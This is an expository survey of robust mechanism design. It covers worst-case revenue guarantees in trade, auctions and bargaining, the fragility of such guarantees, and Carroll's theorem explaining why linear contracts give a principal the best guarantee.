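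This mechanism guarantees an average gain of about 78 out of 100. The figure does not depend on how likely the high cost is, so the designer could have those odds wrong without losing anything from the guarantee. It does depend heavily on the size of h relative to g:

| h divided by g | Share of the gain that can be guaranteed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 95% |
| 1.5 | 78% |
| 1.8 | 43% |
| 2 or more | 0 |

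George Akerlof's 1970 model of a market for "lemons", or bad used cars, is the usual example of how private information prevents trade. In it, the seller knows the good's quality and the buyer does not. With h = 150, the seller's private information does not prevent trade. The good is worth 175 to the buyer on average, so he will pay 160, which a seller with either cost will accept. With h = 250, the buyer's average value is 225, which is less than the high cost. The traders can still agree on a price below 100 when the cost is 0, so they trade half the time.

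The worst information for the designer gives each trader a private signal, and the probability that the cost is high is the buyer's signal divided by the sum of the two signals. A buyer with a low signal therefore suspects that his value is low, and a seller with a low signal suspects that her cost is high. Each also has reason to worry about why the other is willing to trade. When h is at least 2g, practically no trade occurs under this information in any equilibrium of any budget-balanced mechanism, even though both traders know that trading would gain them 100 in total.

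### Bargaining in the shadow of a court

In his 2026 lecture, Brooks presents the same problem as a negotiation. Two parties can share a total of 1 if they agree. If they don't, the total shrinks to δ, and party 1 gets an unknown fraction θ of it. For example, they may be settling a lawsuit whose legal costs would use up part of the money at stake. The designer makes no assumption about how likely each θ is.

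If a trial would consume more than half the money, both parties are certain to accept an even split, because a court could not give either of them as much. If it would consume 40%, party 1 might be sure of winning 90% of the remaining 60%. She would then reject an even split, because she would expect 54% of the original money from a trial.

Brooks's mechanism asks each party for a number aᵢ that expresses how much that party wants to agree. The probability of agreement rises with a₁ + a₂, and party 1's share is

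((1 − δ)a₁ + δa₂)/(a₁ + a₂).

A party who submits 0 is offered δ, which is at least as much as any court would award. This is the trading mechanism with party 1 as the seller, g = 1 − δ and h = δ. If a trial consumes 40%, then δ = 0.6 and h = 1.5g. Settling saves 0.4, and the mechanism guarantees 78% of that saving, for a total of about 0.911.

If a trial would consume less than a third of the money, the guarantee falls to δ, what the parties would get without a mechanism, because under the worst information no equilibrium of any mechanism leads to agreement with positive probability. To use these results, a mediator needs to know only the least a trial would cost, since a mechanism designed for that cost also works when a trial costs more.

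### Lotteries and limits on information

Most of these guarantees depend on randomising. For the single buyer above, randomising the price raises the guarantee from 0.086 to 0.187. With a fixed price, the seller loses the sale if the buyer's information leaves them just unwilling to pay it. A random price, or a chance of winning that changes gradually, has no such single threshold. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that an auction with the highest possible guarantee has to randomise, and Brooks lists randomisation among the features of the approach that he is "not sure what to make of".

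In practice, the designer may be unable to stick to the lottery. Two traders who know nothing about the seller's cost would always trade at a fixed price of 125, but the mechanism above has an equilibrium in which they trade only 78% of the time. When the lottery prevents a trade, both still want to make it. If they expect to trade anyway, they have less reason to submit high numbers and accept worse prices. An auctioneer who has just failed to sell a good is also tempted to try again.

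The problem is smaller for goods that can be divided. Du points out that the probabilities in his auction can instead be quantities, so each bidder receives a share of the good for certain. Brooks, Du and Linchen Zhang have also constructed simpler mechanisms for large markets, in which each buyer has only two actions. These extract the full surplus as the number of buyers and goods grows.

The other way to raise a guarantee is to rule out some information, which Brooks, Du and Alexander Haberman have built into the general theory. The examples above suggest how much this can be worth:

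| Setting | No restriction on information | With a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Two bidders, independent values uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.096 from a first-price auction | 0.333 from a second-price auction, if bidders know their own values and avoid dominated bids |
| Trade with h = 1.5g | 78% of the gain | 100%, if the seller knows the cost and the buyer knows nothing |
| Trade with h = 2.5g | 0 | 50%, under the same restriction |

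The figures for trade under the restriction assume that the traders accept a price that suits them both. A restriction cannot lower a mechanism's guarantee, because the worst case is taken over fewer possibilities, but the mechanism may do worse than its guarantee if the restriction is false. For example, a seller who wrongly believes that bidders know their own values might choose the second-price auction and earn nothing.

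## Selling when the distribution of values is only partly known

Even if buyers know what a good is worth to them, the seller may not know the distribution of their values. She may have enough sales data to estimate the average value, for example, but not the share of buyers who would pay a given price. Carrasco, Farinha Luz and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal selling mechanisms under moment conditions*, looked for the selling mechanism with the highest guaranteed revenue when the seller knows only a few averages of this kind.

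### One buyer with a known average value

Suppose a seller knows only that a single buyer's value is 0.5 on average. Kos and Messner (2015) show in *Selling to the mean* that this is not enough to guarantee her any revenue. Whatever price she charges, the value might be very high in a few rare cases and zero in all others, so that she almost never sells. To guarantee some revenue, she also needs to know an upper limit on the value, which is 1 in this example.

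Let q be the probability that the buyer accepts a price of p. His value is at most p when he refuses and at most 1 when he accepts, so the average value is at most (1 − q)p + q. Since the average is 0.5, q is at least (0.5 − p)/(1 − p), and revenue is at least

p(0.5 − p)/(1 − p).

The seller earns no more than this if the value is always either 1 or just below p. The expression is largest at p = 1 − √0.5 ≈ 0.293, where it is 0.086.

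The seller can do better by tossing a coin between prices of 0.2 and 0.4. The worst distribution for a price of 0.2 has values of 1 and just below 0.2, and the worst for 0.4 has values of 1 and just below 0.4, so no distribution is the worst for both. The first of these is the worst against the coin toss. The value is then 1 with probability 0.375 and the average price is 0.3, so the seller earns 0.375 × 0.3 = 0.1125 on average.

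Let h(p) be the density of the best lottery over prices, which run from τ to 1. A buyer with value v buys at any price up to v, so his expected payment is the integral of p × h(p) from τ to v, which rises with v at the rate v × h(v). The best payment schedule is a straight line above τ. If it rose above a line at some values, the worst distribution would put no weight on those values, and the seller would gain nothing from the higher payments. A straight line requires v × h(v) to be a constant a, so h(p) = a/p. The density must integrate to 1, so a = 1/ln(1/τ).

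A buyer with value v therefore pays at least a(v − τ) on average, so revenue is at least

(0.5 − τ)/ln(1/τ).

This is largest when τ(1 + ln(1/τ)) = 0.5, which gives τ = 0.187 and ln(1/τ) = 1.678. The guarantee is then also 0.187.

The same random price was best for selling a good worth 0 or 1 to a buyer who might have any information about it. That buyer's estimate of the value could have any distribution between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.5, so the seller faces the same problem. The worst distribution is also the same. Under it, the value is at least p with probability 0.187/p for every p from 0.187 to 1, so each of these prices earns 0.187. This is the only distribution that limits the seller to 0.187. If no price earns more than that, the probability of a value of at least p is at most 0.187/p, and the mean can reach 0.5 only if the probability equals 0.187/p at every price from 0.187 to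 1.

The guarantee falls as the highest possible value rises, but much more slowly with a random price than with a fixed one:

| Highest possible value (average 0.5) | Guarantee of the best fixed price | Guarantee of the best random price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.086 | 0.187 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.135 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.087 |
| 100 | 0.0006 | 0.059 |

A seller who is slightly wrong about the average value loses only a little. If the true average is 0.45, the random price in the example still earns at least 0.263/1.678 = 0.157.

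Carrasco and colleagues extend the solution to a seller who knows more about the distribution, such as its variance. If she knows the averages of v, v², …, vᴺ, the best expected payment is a polynomial of degree N in the buyer's value, adjusted so that it is never negative and never falls as the value rises. These averages determine the average of any such polynomial, so nothing else about the distribution affects her revenue. Kos and Messner find that when the mean and variance are known and values have no upper limit, the density of the price has the form a/p + b.

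### Several goods with unknown correlation

In *Robustness and Separation in Multidimensional Screening* (Carroll 2017), a seller has several goods for one buyer. She knows the distribution of the buyer's value for each good, but not how the values are correlated. Suppose there are two goods, each worth 1 or 2 with equal probability. She can charge 1 for each good, or sell them only as a bundle for 3.

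| Correlation between the two values | Revenue from separate prices | Revenue from the bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Always equal | 2 | 1.5 |
| Independent | 2 | 2.25 |
| Never equal | 2 | 3 |

Separate prices earn 2 whatever the correlation, because revenue from each good depends only on its own distribution. This alone doesn't prove that they are the best choice because, as Carroll points out, revenue from some bundling scheme might vary with the correlation and still always exceed 2. But if the two values are always equal, the goods are interchangeable to the buyer, and selling them is like selling a single good worth 2 or 4, which earns at most 2. So no mechanism can guarantee more than 2.

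Carroll proves that selling goods separately has the highest guarantee for any number of goods and any distributions of their values. The result also holds if each good comes in several qualities at different prices. His proof constructs a joint distribution under which the virtual value of any combination of goods is the sum of the virtual values of its parts, so the seller cannot gain by linking the goods. He advises sellers who don't know enough to bundle well to sell each good separately.

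That advice depends on what the seller knows. Suppose she knows only that each of two goods is worth 0.5 on average and at most 1. The bundle is then worth 1 on average and at most 2, which is the one-buyer problem with every number doubled. A random price for the bundle guarantees 0.373, the same as two random prices for the separate goods. *Robust Selling Mechanisms* (Carrasco, Farinha Luz and colleagues, 2015) shows that bundling everything and selling separately are both optimal in such cases. *Robustly Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods* (Che and Zhong, 2023) finds that partial or full bundling is best when the seller has certain kinds of information about groups of goods. For example, if she knows that the two values in the table always add up to 3, she should sell the bundle for 3.

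### Bidders with unknown correlation

An auctioneer may also know the distribution of each bidder's value without knowing how the values are correlated. He and Li (2020), in *Correlation-Robust Auction Design*, argue that this is common, because estimating a joint distribution takes far more data than estimating each bidder's own distribution, and some sellers, such as those online, cannot identify their bidders.

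Suppose there are n bidders, each with a value uniform between 0 and 1. A second-price auction without a reserve price earns the second-highest value. To find the lowest this can be on average, let t = 1 − 1/n and count every value above t as t. The highest of these capped values is at most t, and each of the others is at most the second-highest value, so

sum of the capped values ≤ t + (n − 1) × second-highest value.

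Suppose each of n bidders has a value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, but the seller doesn't know how the values are correlated. A second-price auction with no reserve price earns the second-highest value. To bound its average, cap each value at t = (n − 1)/n. The highest capped value is at most t, and each of the others is at most the second-highest value, so the capped values sum to at most t plus n − 1 times the second-highest value. A capped value averages t − t²/2, so taking averages on both sides shows that the second-highest value averages at least t/2. The guarantee is exactly t/2, because one bidder, equally likely to be any of them, might have a value above t while all the others share a single value below t.

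No auction can guarantee more than 1/2, since all the bidders might have the same value, and the good is then worth only 1/2 on average. The plain second-price auction therefore guarantees 75% of the maximum possible with four bidders and 90% with ten. He and Li show that, for any distribution with values between 0 and 1, its guarantee is at most 1/n below the maximum possible.

With few bidders, a reserve price helps. These are the figures for two bidders:

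| Reserve price | Revenue if values are independent | Guarantee over all correlations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 1/2 | 0.417 | 0.313 |
| 1/3 | 0.395 | 0.333 |
| Random, uniform between 0 and 3/4 | 0.380 | 0.375 |

Myerson's reserve for independent values is 1/2, and the fixed reserve with the highest guarantee is 1/3. The random reserve does better because it nearly removes the effect of correlation. If the two values are x and y, both below 3/4, the seller earns x²/1.5 + y²/1.5 on average. Each term depends on only one bidder's value, so correlation between the values doesn't matter. He and Li show that a suitable random reserve gives the highest guarantee among dominant-strategy auctions that sell only to the highest bidder. They also suggest that unknown correlation could be one reason real sellers set lower reserves than standard theory recommends.

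A seller may know only the average of each bidder's value and the highest possible value. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Auction Design under Mean Constraints* (2019) finds that a second-price auction with a random reserve is again best in a wide class of auctions, and that the reserve matters less often as the number of bidders grows. *An Optimal Distributionally Robust Auction* (2020) studies sellers who cannot use a lottery. If all bidders have the same average value, a lottery adds at most 13.3% of the highest possible value to the guarantee.

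### What past auctions reveal

A seller may have only summary figures from earlier auctions. *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* (Bachrach, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers bidders whose values are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution between 0 and 1. The seller might know the average highest value, which is the average top bid in past second-price auctions without a reserve, or the average second-highest value, which is the average price in those auctions.

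If the seller knows that the second-highest value averages η, a plain second-price auction earns η on average, because the winner pays the second-highest value. To show that no mechanism guarantees more, suppose each bidder's value is at least p with probability a/p, for every p from a to 1. Virtual values are then 0 for every value below 1, and 1 for a value of exactly 1. No auction can earn more on average than the probability that at least one of n bidders has a value of 1, which is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. The second-highest value also averages 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. If a is chosen so that this equals η, the distribution fits what the seller knows, and no auction earns more than η under it.

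If the seller knows only the average of the bidders' highest value, a plain second-price auction is no longer best. Suppose there are two bidders and this average is 0.5. Each might independently have a value of 1 with probability 0.293 and zero otherwise. The auction then earns money only if both values are 1, so its average revenue is 0.086. Adding the best random reserve price guarantees average revenue of at least 0.2095. If the values may also be correlated in any way, the guarantee falls to 0.187, the same as for a single buyer, because every bidder but one might have a value of zero.

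A seller who knows both averages should use a plain auction if competition is strong enough, which in the example means an average second-highest value of at least 0.2095. Otherwise she should add a random reserve price.

In all these cases, no mechanism that lets bidders take part safely has a higher guarantee, even with side bets. Chung and Ely reached a similar conclusion for a seller who knows the distribution of values but not the bidders' beliefs.

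Tang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information*, assume that the seller knows the whole distribution of one ranked value, such as the highest, but not which bidder it belongs to. The bidders' values are independent but may have different distributions. Suppose the highest value is uniform between 0 and 1. One bidder's value might have this distribution while the others' values are all zero. The seller could then earn at most 1/4, by charging that bidder 1/2, so she cannot guarantee more than 1/4. She can guarantee that much by offering the good to all bidders at 1/2.

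| What the seller knows | What has the highest guarantee |
|---|---|
| Average highest value | Second-price auction with a random reserve |
| Average second-highest value | Second-price auction without a reserve |
| Both averages | One of these two, depending on how strong competition is |
| Distribution of the highest value | A posted price |
| Distribution of a value ranked between the highest and the lowest | Second-price auction with the best fixed reserve, under a regularity condition |
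| Distribution of the lowest value | Myerson's auction for the one distribution that fits if all bidders are alike, with ties broken at random |

If the seller has seen the second-highest value but the regularity condition fails, a second-price auction with a reserve price still achieves at least 58.6% of the best possible guarantee.

### Guarantees that fail just outside the assumed set

All these guarantees depend on the seller being right about the set of possible distributions. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, show that a slight error can reduce her revenue to zero. Suppose she knows only that the median value is 0.5. If she charges 0.5, at least half of buyers accept, so her expected revenue is at least 0.25, and no other mechanism guarantees as much. But if half of the values are zero and half are 0.49, the median is slightly lower than she thought and nobody buys.

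Ball and Kattwinkel call a guarantee robust if revenue falls at most slightly below it under every distribution close to the assumed set. Two distributions are close if one can be turned into the other by moving most values slightly and a small share by any amount.

Several published mechanisms fail this standard. In Guo and Shmaya's 2023 model of project choice, an agent proposes a project and a principal decides whether to adopt it. She wants to limit her regret, which is the difference between what the best available project would give her and what she gets. Suppose she is sure that every project is worth between 1/2 and 1 to the agent and between 0 and 1 to her. The best rule adopts any project worth at least 2/3 to her, and adopts any other with probability 1/2 divided by its value to the agent. This rule keeps her expected regret to at most 1/3.

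Suppose the agent has two projects. The first is worth 0.5 to him and 1 to the principal, and the second is worth 1 to him and nothing to her. He expects 0.5 from proposing either, so he is willing to propose the first, and her regret is zero. If the first is worth only 0.49 to him, he proposes the second, and her regret is 1.

Hu and Weng's 2021 model of persuasion has the same weakness. The best evidence is just strong enough to convince the most sceptical listener the sender considers possible, so it fails to convince anyone slightly more sceptical. In a 2025 model by Durandard and colleagues, an agent is paid to search for good projects, and the best contract leaves him just willing to start. If searching costs him slightly more than the principal thinks, he doesn't start and she gets nothing. Bergemann and Schlag's 2008 rule for limiting a seller's regret also fails in some cases.

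These mechanisms fail because the designer fits them to a worst case with only a few possible values. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that when a seller's worst-case distribution has a finite number of values, any positive guarantee based on that distribution is fragile. The best mechanism against such a distribution charges some buyer his full value, so it loses him if his value is slightly lower. They add that almost any simple mechanism is optimal in the worst case under some assumption. For instance, a price of 0.3 is best for a seller who knows only that 40% of values are at least 0.3.

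Carrasco and colleagues' random price passes the test because a small change in the buyer's value changes the expected payment only slightly. For the same reason, a second-price auction passes if it has no reserve or a reserve drawn from a continuous distribution. Carroll's separate prices pass if the buyer's value for each good has zero probability of equaling its price. The two-good example above violates this condition. If the low value is 0.99 instead of 1, separate prices of 1 earn 1 instead of 2. Carroll's linear contracts also pass if they pay the agent something.

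Every guarantee based on a known average of a continuous quantity is robust. Suppose the seller knows that the average value is 0.25, and consider again the distribution with half of the values at zero and half at 0.49. Its average is 0.245, and moving about 1% of buyers from 0.49 to 1 raises it to 0.25. The resulting distribution is almost identical to the original and fits her information, so her guarantee already covers it. Raising the median to 0.5, by contrast, would require changing the values of half of all buyers.

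To make a fragile guarantee robust, Ball and Kattwinkel enlarge the set of distributions to include every distribution within a chosen distance of the original set, then solve the problem again. One suitable distance is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which values must move to turn one distribution into another.

Suppose the seller who thinks the median is 0.5 allows for a distance of 0.005. In the worst case, half of the values are zero, and the rest are at most 0.5 and average 0.49. Selling to the upper half is then the known-average problem with an average of 0.49 and a maximum of 0.5. The best price is drawn at random between 0.403 and 0.5, with density proportional to 1/p, and guarantees expected revenue of 0.202. The best fixed price, 0.429, guarantees 0.184 over the larger set, and a fixed price of 0.5 guarantees nothing. If the median is exactly 0.5, the random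 price earns at least 0.225, compared with 0.25 from the fixed price of 0.5.

If the true distribution lies slightly outside the larger set, the random price's guarantee falls only a little, by about 0.005 for each further 0.001 of distance. The seller still has to choose how far to enlarge the set, and allowing for a distance of 0.05 instead of 0.005 lowers the best guarantee from 0.202 to 0.110.

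## Carroll's theorem: why a fixed share of output gives the best guarantee

In the auctions so far, the seller was unsure about the bidders' values or information. An employer may instead be unsure what her worker is able to do. In what economists call a hidden-effort problem, an agent takes an action that requires effort, the action produces a random output, and the principal who hired him sees only the output. She offers a contract w that pays him w(y) for output y. Many real contracts pay a fixed share of output, such as a 10% commission, and economists have long struggled to explain why.

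### The textbook contract

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out the best contract for a principal who knows how effort affects output. If effort can only be high or low and the principal is neutral to risk, his condition becomes

1/u′(w(y)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(y)/f_H(y)].

Here f_H(y) and f_L(y) are the probabilities of output y under high and low effort, u′ is the value to the agent of a little more money, and λ and μ are positive constants. The ratio f_H(y)/f_L(y) is called the likelihood ratio. The agent earns more for outputs that are stronger evidence of high effort, whether or not they are worth more to the principal.

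Suppose a salesman sells 100 or 200 in a slow month and 300 or 400 in a busy one, and the two are equally likely. He reaches the higher figure with probability 0.8 if he works hard and 0.2 if he doesn't. Working hard costs him 30. If he and his employer are risk-neutral and his pay cannot be negative, one of the best contracts pays him 50 for sales of 200 or 400 and nothing for 100 or 300. Hard work raises his expected pay from 10 to 40, which just covers its cost. He earns nothing for sales of 300 because they suggest that he slacked in a busy month.

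The principal keeps 240 on average. To motivate the salesman with a share of sales, she would have to give him half and keep only 140, so the odd-looking bonus is far better if her figures are right. But a salesman who has sold 300 could hide 100 and collect the bonus. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) calls such pay empirically implausible and notes that economists can rule it out by assuming that agents can destroy output.

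This repair still leaves pay dependent on the exact probabilities. In Holmström's 1979 example of a machine repairman, the best pay is (1/4 + x/2)² when the machine's running time x follows an exponential distribution. Other distributions give contracts with quite different shapes, some with two peaks. Carroll points out that nobody could specify all the probabilities and preferences the formula needs, and that the same few simple contracts appear in jobs where there is no reason to expect similar likelihood ratios.

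### What a share of output guarantees

In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) assumes that the principal knows only some of the agent's possible actions. Each action consists of a probability distribution over output and a nonnegative cost to the agent. The agent may also have any number of actions unknown to the principal. He chooses the action that gives him the highest expected pay minus cost, and breaks ties in the principal's favor. Both are risk-neutral. Output is never negative, and neither is pay, a restriction called limited liability. The principal judges a contract by her lowest expected profit over all the sets of actions the agent might have.

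A linear contract pays the agent a share α of output. Suppose the principal knows one action, which yields 100 on average and costs the agent 25, and she offers him half of the output. Her guarantee takes three steps to find:

1. The agent can earn 50 − 25 = 25 by taking the known action. Having other actions can't make him worse off, so he earns at least 25 after costs.
2. Costs are never negative, so his expected pay is also at least 25.
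3. The principal keeps as much as she pays him, so she expects at least 25 too.

With a share α, she keeps (1 − α)/α for every unit she pays. Her guarantee is therefore

(1 − α)/α × (100α − 25) = 125 − 100α − 25/α,

which is largest when α² = 25/100, or α = 1/2.

| Agent's share | What he earns from the known action | Principal's guarantee | Principal's profit if he takes the known action |
|---|---|---|---|
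| 25% | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| 40% | 15 | 22.5 | 60 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 60% | 35 | 23.3 | 40 |
| 80% | 55 | 13.8 | 20 |
| 100% | 75 | 0 | 0 |

The guarantee of 25 is exact. The agent might have a free action that yields slightly more than 50 on average. He would prefer it to the known action because his half of the output would be more than 25, and the principal would keep barely more than 25.

A principal who was sure that the agent could take only the known action or do nothing would pay him 25% of output and keep 75. But if he also has a free action that yields 1, he will take that, because the known action earns him nothing after costs. She then keeps 0.75. Doubling his share would protect her against such unknown actions, though she would keep 25 less if there were none.

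For a known action that yields Y on average and costs c, with Y greater than c, the best share is √(c/Y) and the guarantee is (√Y − √c)². If Y is 100, the figures are:

| Cost of the known action | Best share | Guarantee | Profit if she is sure of his actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 81 | 99 |
| 4 | 20% | 64 | 96 |
| 25 | 50% | 25 | 75 |
| 64 | 80% | 4 | 36 |

A principal who knows several actions bases the share on the one with the largest √Y − √c, which may not be the one that creates the most value. If she also knows an action that yields 64 and costs 4, she can guarantee herself (8 − 2)² = 36 by giving the agent 25% of output, even though this action creates 60 after costs and the earlier one creates 75.

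### Why no other contract guarantees more

Carroll proved that no contract has a higher guarantee than the best linear one. His proof takes an arbitrary contract and finds a linear contract with at least as high a guarantee.

Suppose output can be 0, 100 or 200, and the known action produces these with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. It still costs 25. The principal considers paying a bonus of 60 for any output of 100 or more. The agent then expects 45 from the known action, or 20 after costs.

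On a graph with output on the horizontal axis and pay on the vertical one, the contract consists of the points (0, 0), (100, 60) and (200, 60). Every action gives a point whose coordinates are its average output and average pay. This point is a weighted average of the contract's points, so it lies in their convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing them. The points that actions can give therefore fill a triangle.

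The agent takes only actions with average pay of at least 20, so only the part of the triangle at height 20 or above matters. The principal's profit is average output, the horizontal coordinate, minus average pay, the vertical one. Her profit is lowest, at 13.3, where the left edge of the triangle crosses height 20 at an average output of 33.3. It can fall to about this level if the agent has a free action that yields 100 slightly more than a third of the time and nothing otherwise.

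Extended into a straight line, the left edge rises by 0.6 for each unit of output, and no part of the contract lies above it. The line is itself a contract, one that pays the agent 60% of output. It never pays him less than the old contract, and his earnings from the known action rise from 20 to 35. At the worst point of the old contract, the principal kept 2/3 of a unit for each unit she paid. Under the new contract, she does so at every level of output. Her guarantee therefore rises from 2/3 × 20 = 13.3 to 2/3 × 35 = 23.3.

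The general argument uses a line that touches the convex hull at the worst point and has the whole contract on or below it:

w(y) ≤ αy + β for every output y.

Carroll proves that such a line exists, with α between 0 and 1, for every contract worth considering, meaning one that guarantees something and at least as much as paying nothing. Rearranging the inequality gives

y − w(y) ≥ [(1 − α)w(y) − β]/α.

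If V is the most the agent can earn from the known actions, his average pay is at least V, so the principal's profit averages at least [(1 − α)V − β]/α. The original contract guarantees exactly this much, because the inequality holds with equality at the worst point. Under the new contract αy + β, the inequality holds with equality at every output. The new contract pays the agent at least as much as the original at every output, so he can still earn at least V from the known actions, and the new guarantee is at least as high. Because β is the agent's pay when output is zero, it cannot be negative. Removing it saves the principal β without changing which action the agent prefers, and leaves the linear contract αy.

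If the known action can produce every possible output, as it can here, only linear contracts reach the highest guarantee. Otherwise, a nonlinear contract may do equally well. For example, if the known action always yielded exactly 100, a bonus of 50 for reaching 100 would also guarantee 25.

Carroll credits Lucas Maestri with a shorter proof. The bonus contract pays out 45% of the known action's output on average, so the proof replaces it with a 45% share. The agent again earns 20 from the known action. Suppose he prefers a free action that yields 45 on average, which leaves the principal with 24.75. Under the bonus contract, he might have a free action that produces the known action's distribution of output with probability 45% and nothing otherwise. He would take it, and the principal would again keep 24.75. Every bad case for the share therefore has an equally bad counterpart for the bonus.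 Carroll prefers the argument with the line because it also works when the principal sees more than output.

### Where the assumptions matter

A linear contract gives the best guarantee only when limited liability protects the agent from large losses. Without that protection, the principal could sell the business to the agent by letting him keep all the output in exchange for a fee of 75. He would accept because the known action covers the fee and his costs, and she would have 75 whatever else he could do. If the lowest permitted payment is not zero, the best contract pays that amount plus a share of output.

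The agent's private benefits must also have a limit. Suppose some unknown actions might give him private benefits of up to 10. He might then accept 10 less in pay than he could earn from the known action, so the principal has to treat its cost as 35. The best share rises to 59%, and the guarantee falls to 16.7. If private benefits could reach 75, for instance because he could steal much of the output, no contract would guarantee the principal anything.

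One extra action is enough to produce the worst case, so the result does not depend on the agent having many hidden options. But the principal must be unable to rule out any particular kind of action. If she knew that the unknown actions were all close to the known one, the proof would fail, because the worst point might lie inside the convex hull, where no supporting line could touch it.

Many economists assume linear contracts in standard models with known actions because this makes the models easier to solve. Carroll warns that his theorem does not justify this practice. In the example, a principal who is sure of the agent's actions and can only use linear contracts offers 25% of output, whereas Carroll's principal offers 50%.

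### Cost limits, participation and menus

Because a free action that yields 50 may seem far-fetched, Carroll also considers a principal who knows that producing x on average costs the agent at least b(x), where b is a convex function. The best contract is still linear. Suppose that producing x costs at least x²/800. With a share of one half, the agent switches from the known action only to one that yields at least 58.6, because anything less would leave him with under 25 after its minimum cost. The guarantee rises from 25 to 29.3, and in this case the best share is still one half.

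If the principal also observes other quantities that bear on the minimum cost, such as hours worked or the quality of materials, the best contract is a fixed amount plus a constant rate for each observed quantity. If the minimum cost depends on the variance of output as well as its average, the best contract is quadratic in output.

If the agent has another job offer, the contract must let him expect at least a certain amount from the known actions. Suppose this amount is 35 in the example. The principal could keep the agent's share at 50% and add a fixed payment of 10, which would lower her guarantee from 25 to 15. If she raised his share to 60% instead, he would also expect 35, but her guarantee would be 23.3. Carroll proves that raising the share is always at least as good as adding a fixed payment for meeting such a participation constraint.

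A principal might hope to do better by offering a menu of contracts, since the agent's choice could reveal what he can do and knowing his actions would help her. If she knew that he had a free action yielding 50, for example, she could pay him nothing and keep 50. Carroll shows that, whatever the set of actions, a principal who knew it could get at least some fixed amount more than 25. This differs from the auctions, where a worst information structure limited every mechanism to the best guarantee.

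Even so, a menu does not raise the guarantee. Suppose the menu guarantees G, and let w₀ be the contract that an agent with only the known actions would choose from it. If w₀ alone guaranteed less than G, there would be an unknown action that the agent would prefer under w₀ and that would leave the principal with less than G. An agent with this action would also take it when offered the menu, and would choose a contract that pays him at least as much for it as w₀ does. The principal would again get less than G, so the menu could not guarantee G. However, the principal should be able to raise the guarantee by choosing the contract at random. Carroll infers this because she could get more than 25 against any set of actions she knew, but he leaves open which random contract is best.

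### Earlier explanations of linear pay

Leonid Hurwicz proposed maximin for mechanism design in 1972, and Hurwicz and Shapiro (1977), in *Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain Under Incomplete Information*, applied a worst-case criterion to sharecropping. A landlord's worker bears a cost of ay² to produce y, where a is unknown. A worker who keeps a share k produces k/(2a), so the landlord gets k(1 − k)/(2a). Whatever a is, this is largest at k = 1/2, where the landlord gets 1/(8a), half of the most that a landlord who knew a could get with any contract. Hurwicz and Shapiro prove that no other contract in a very broad class guarantees a larger fraction. The guarantee has to be a fraction because a may be so large that the crop is close to nothing.

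Their result explains the even split common in sharecropping, but the best share depends on how cost rises with output. If cost rose with the cube of output, the best share would be a third. They also show that if the landlord knows an upper or lower limit on a, some other contract serves the landlord at least as well as the even split with every possible worker, and better with some.

Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the best-known explanation in 1987. Holmström's lecture illustrates it with a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. If she is far short of the target near the end of the month, she may push sales into the next month, and she may do the same if she has already reached it. A constant commission gives her no reason to do this, because one more sale always earns her the same amount. In their model, the agent chooses her effort repeatedly after seeing her results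 so far, and the best contract is linear in the final total. The best share is

α = 1/(1 + rσ²c″),

where r measures her aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of output and c″ is the rate at which the cost of extra effort rises.

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the principal knows everything except the agent's effort. Carroll argues that linear pay arises there from assumptions that make the problem look the same at every moment, such as risk aversion that does not change with wealth. Holmström and Milgrom suspected that the point about the robustness of linear pay "cannot be made effectively in any traditional Bayesian model". The agent's share in their model falls when output becomes noisier. In Carroll's model everyone is risk-neutral, so noise does not affect the share, which depends on the cost of the known action relative to its output.

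Diamond's *Managerial Incentives* (1995) comes closer to Carroll's reasoning. A manager decides whether to make an effort, then chooses among strategies with different distributions of profit. Nonlinear pay can make effort cheaper to induce, but it leads him to choose worse strategies. If his choices affect billions in profit and a few million is enough to motivate him, the loss from worse strategies outweighs the savings on pay, and the best contract is close to linear. This holds only if he has enough freedom to shift probability between outcomes.

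In another version, the manager can also take any fair gamble, whether or not he makes an effort. Suppose effort costs him 10 and raises average profit from 60 to 100, and profit can be at most 200. A share of 25% is just enough to motivate him and pays him 25 on average. A bonus of 50 for a profit of 200 gives him the same incentive and the same average pay, because he would gamble to reach 200 with probability 0.5 after making an effort and 0.3 otherwise. Diamond's argument shows that linear pay is as good as any other contract, while uncertainty about which gambles exist can make it strictly better.

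Chassang (2011), in *Calibrated Incentive Contracts*, derived the same lower bound as Carroll on profit under linear pay, for an investor who hires a manager to choose her assets. He measured her profit as a fraction of the most value the two could have created together. If costs are at most a fraction ρ of the gross return in that best case, the contract with the highest guarantee gives the manager a share √ρ of his gains and losses and guarantees the investor a fraction (1 − √ρ)/(1 + √ρ) of that maximum. When ρ is 1/4, as in the example with an output of 100 and a cost of 25, the share is 1/2 and the fraction is 1/3, which matches Carroll's guarantee of 25 out of a possible 75. Chassang's contract makes the manager pay for losses, so he also designs contracts for long relationships that come close to the same performance without ever charging the manager.

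In *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, Zuo (2026) finds that linear contracts also do best in the worst case when the principal is uncertain about the distribution of results rather than the available actions. In this model, the principal knows the average result of each level of effort but nothing else about its distribution.

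## How far the case for linear contracts extends

Carroll's theorem covers one principal who offers one contract to one risk-neutral agent and knows only some of his possible actions. Economists have since changed these assumptions one at a time to see when a fixed share of output still gives the best guarantee.

### The two conditions behind the argument

*A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models* (Walton and Carroll, 2022) replaces the single agent with a counterparty that could be a person or a whole firm. For each contract, the principal lists the probability distributions over output that the counterparty might produce in response, and she judges the contract by the worst one. Linear contracts give her the highest guarantee if these sets of distributions meet two conditions.

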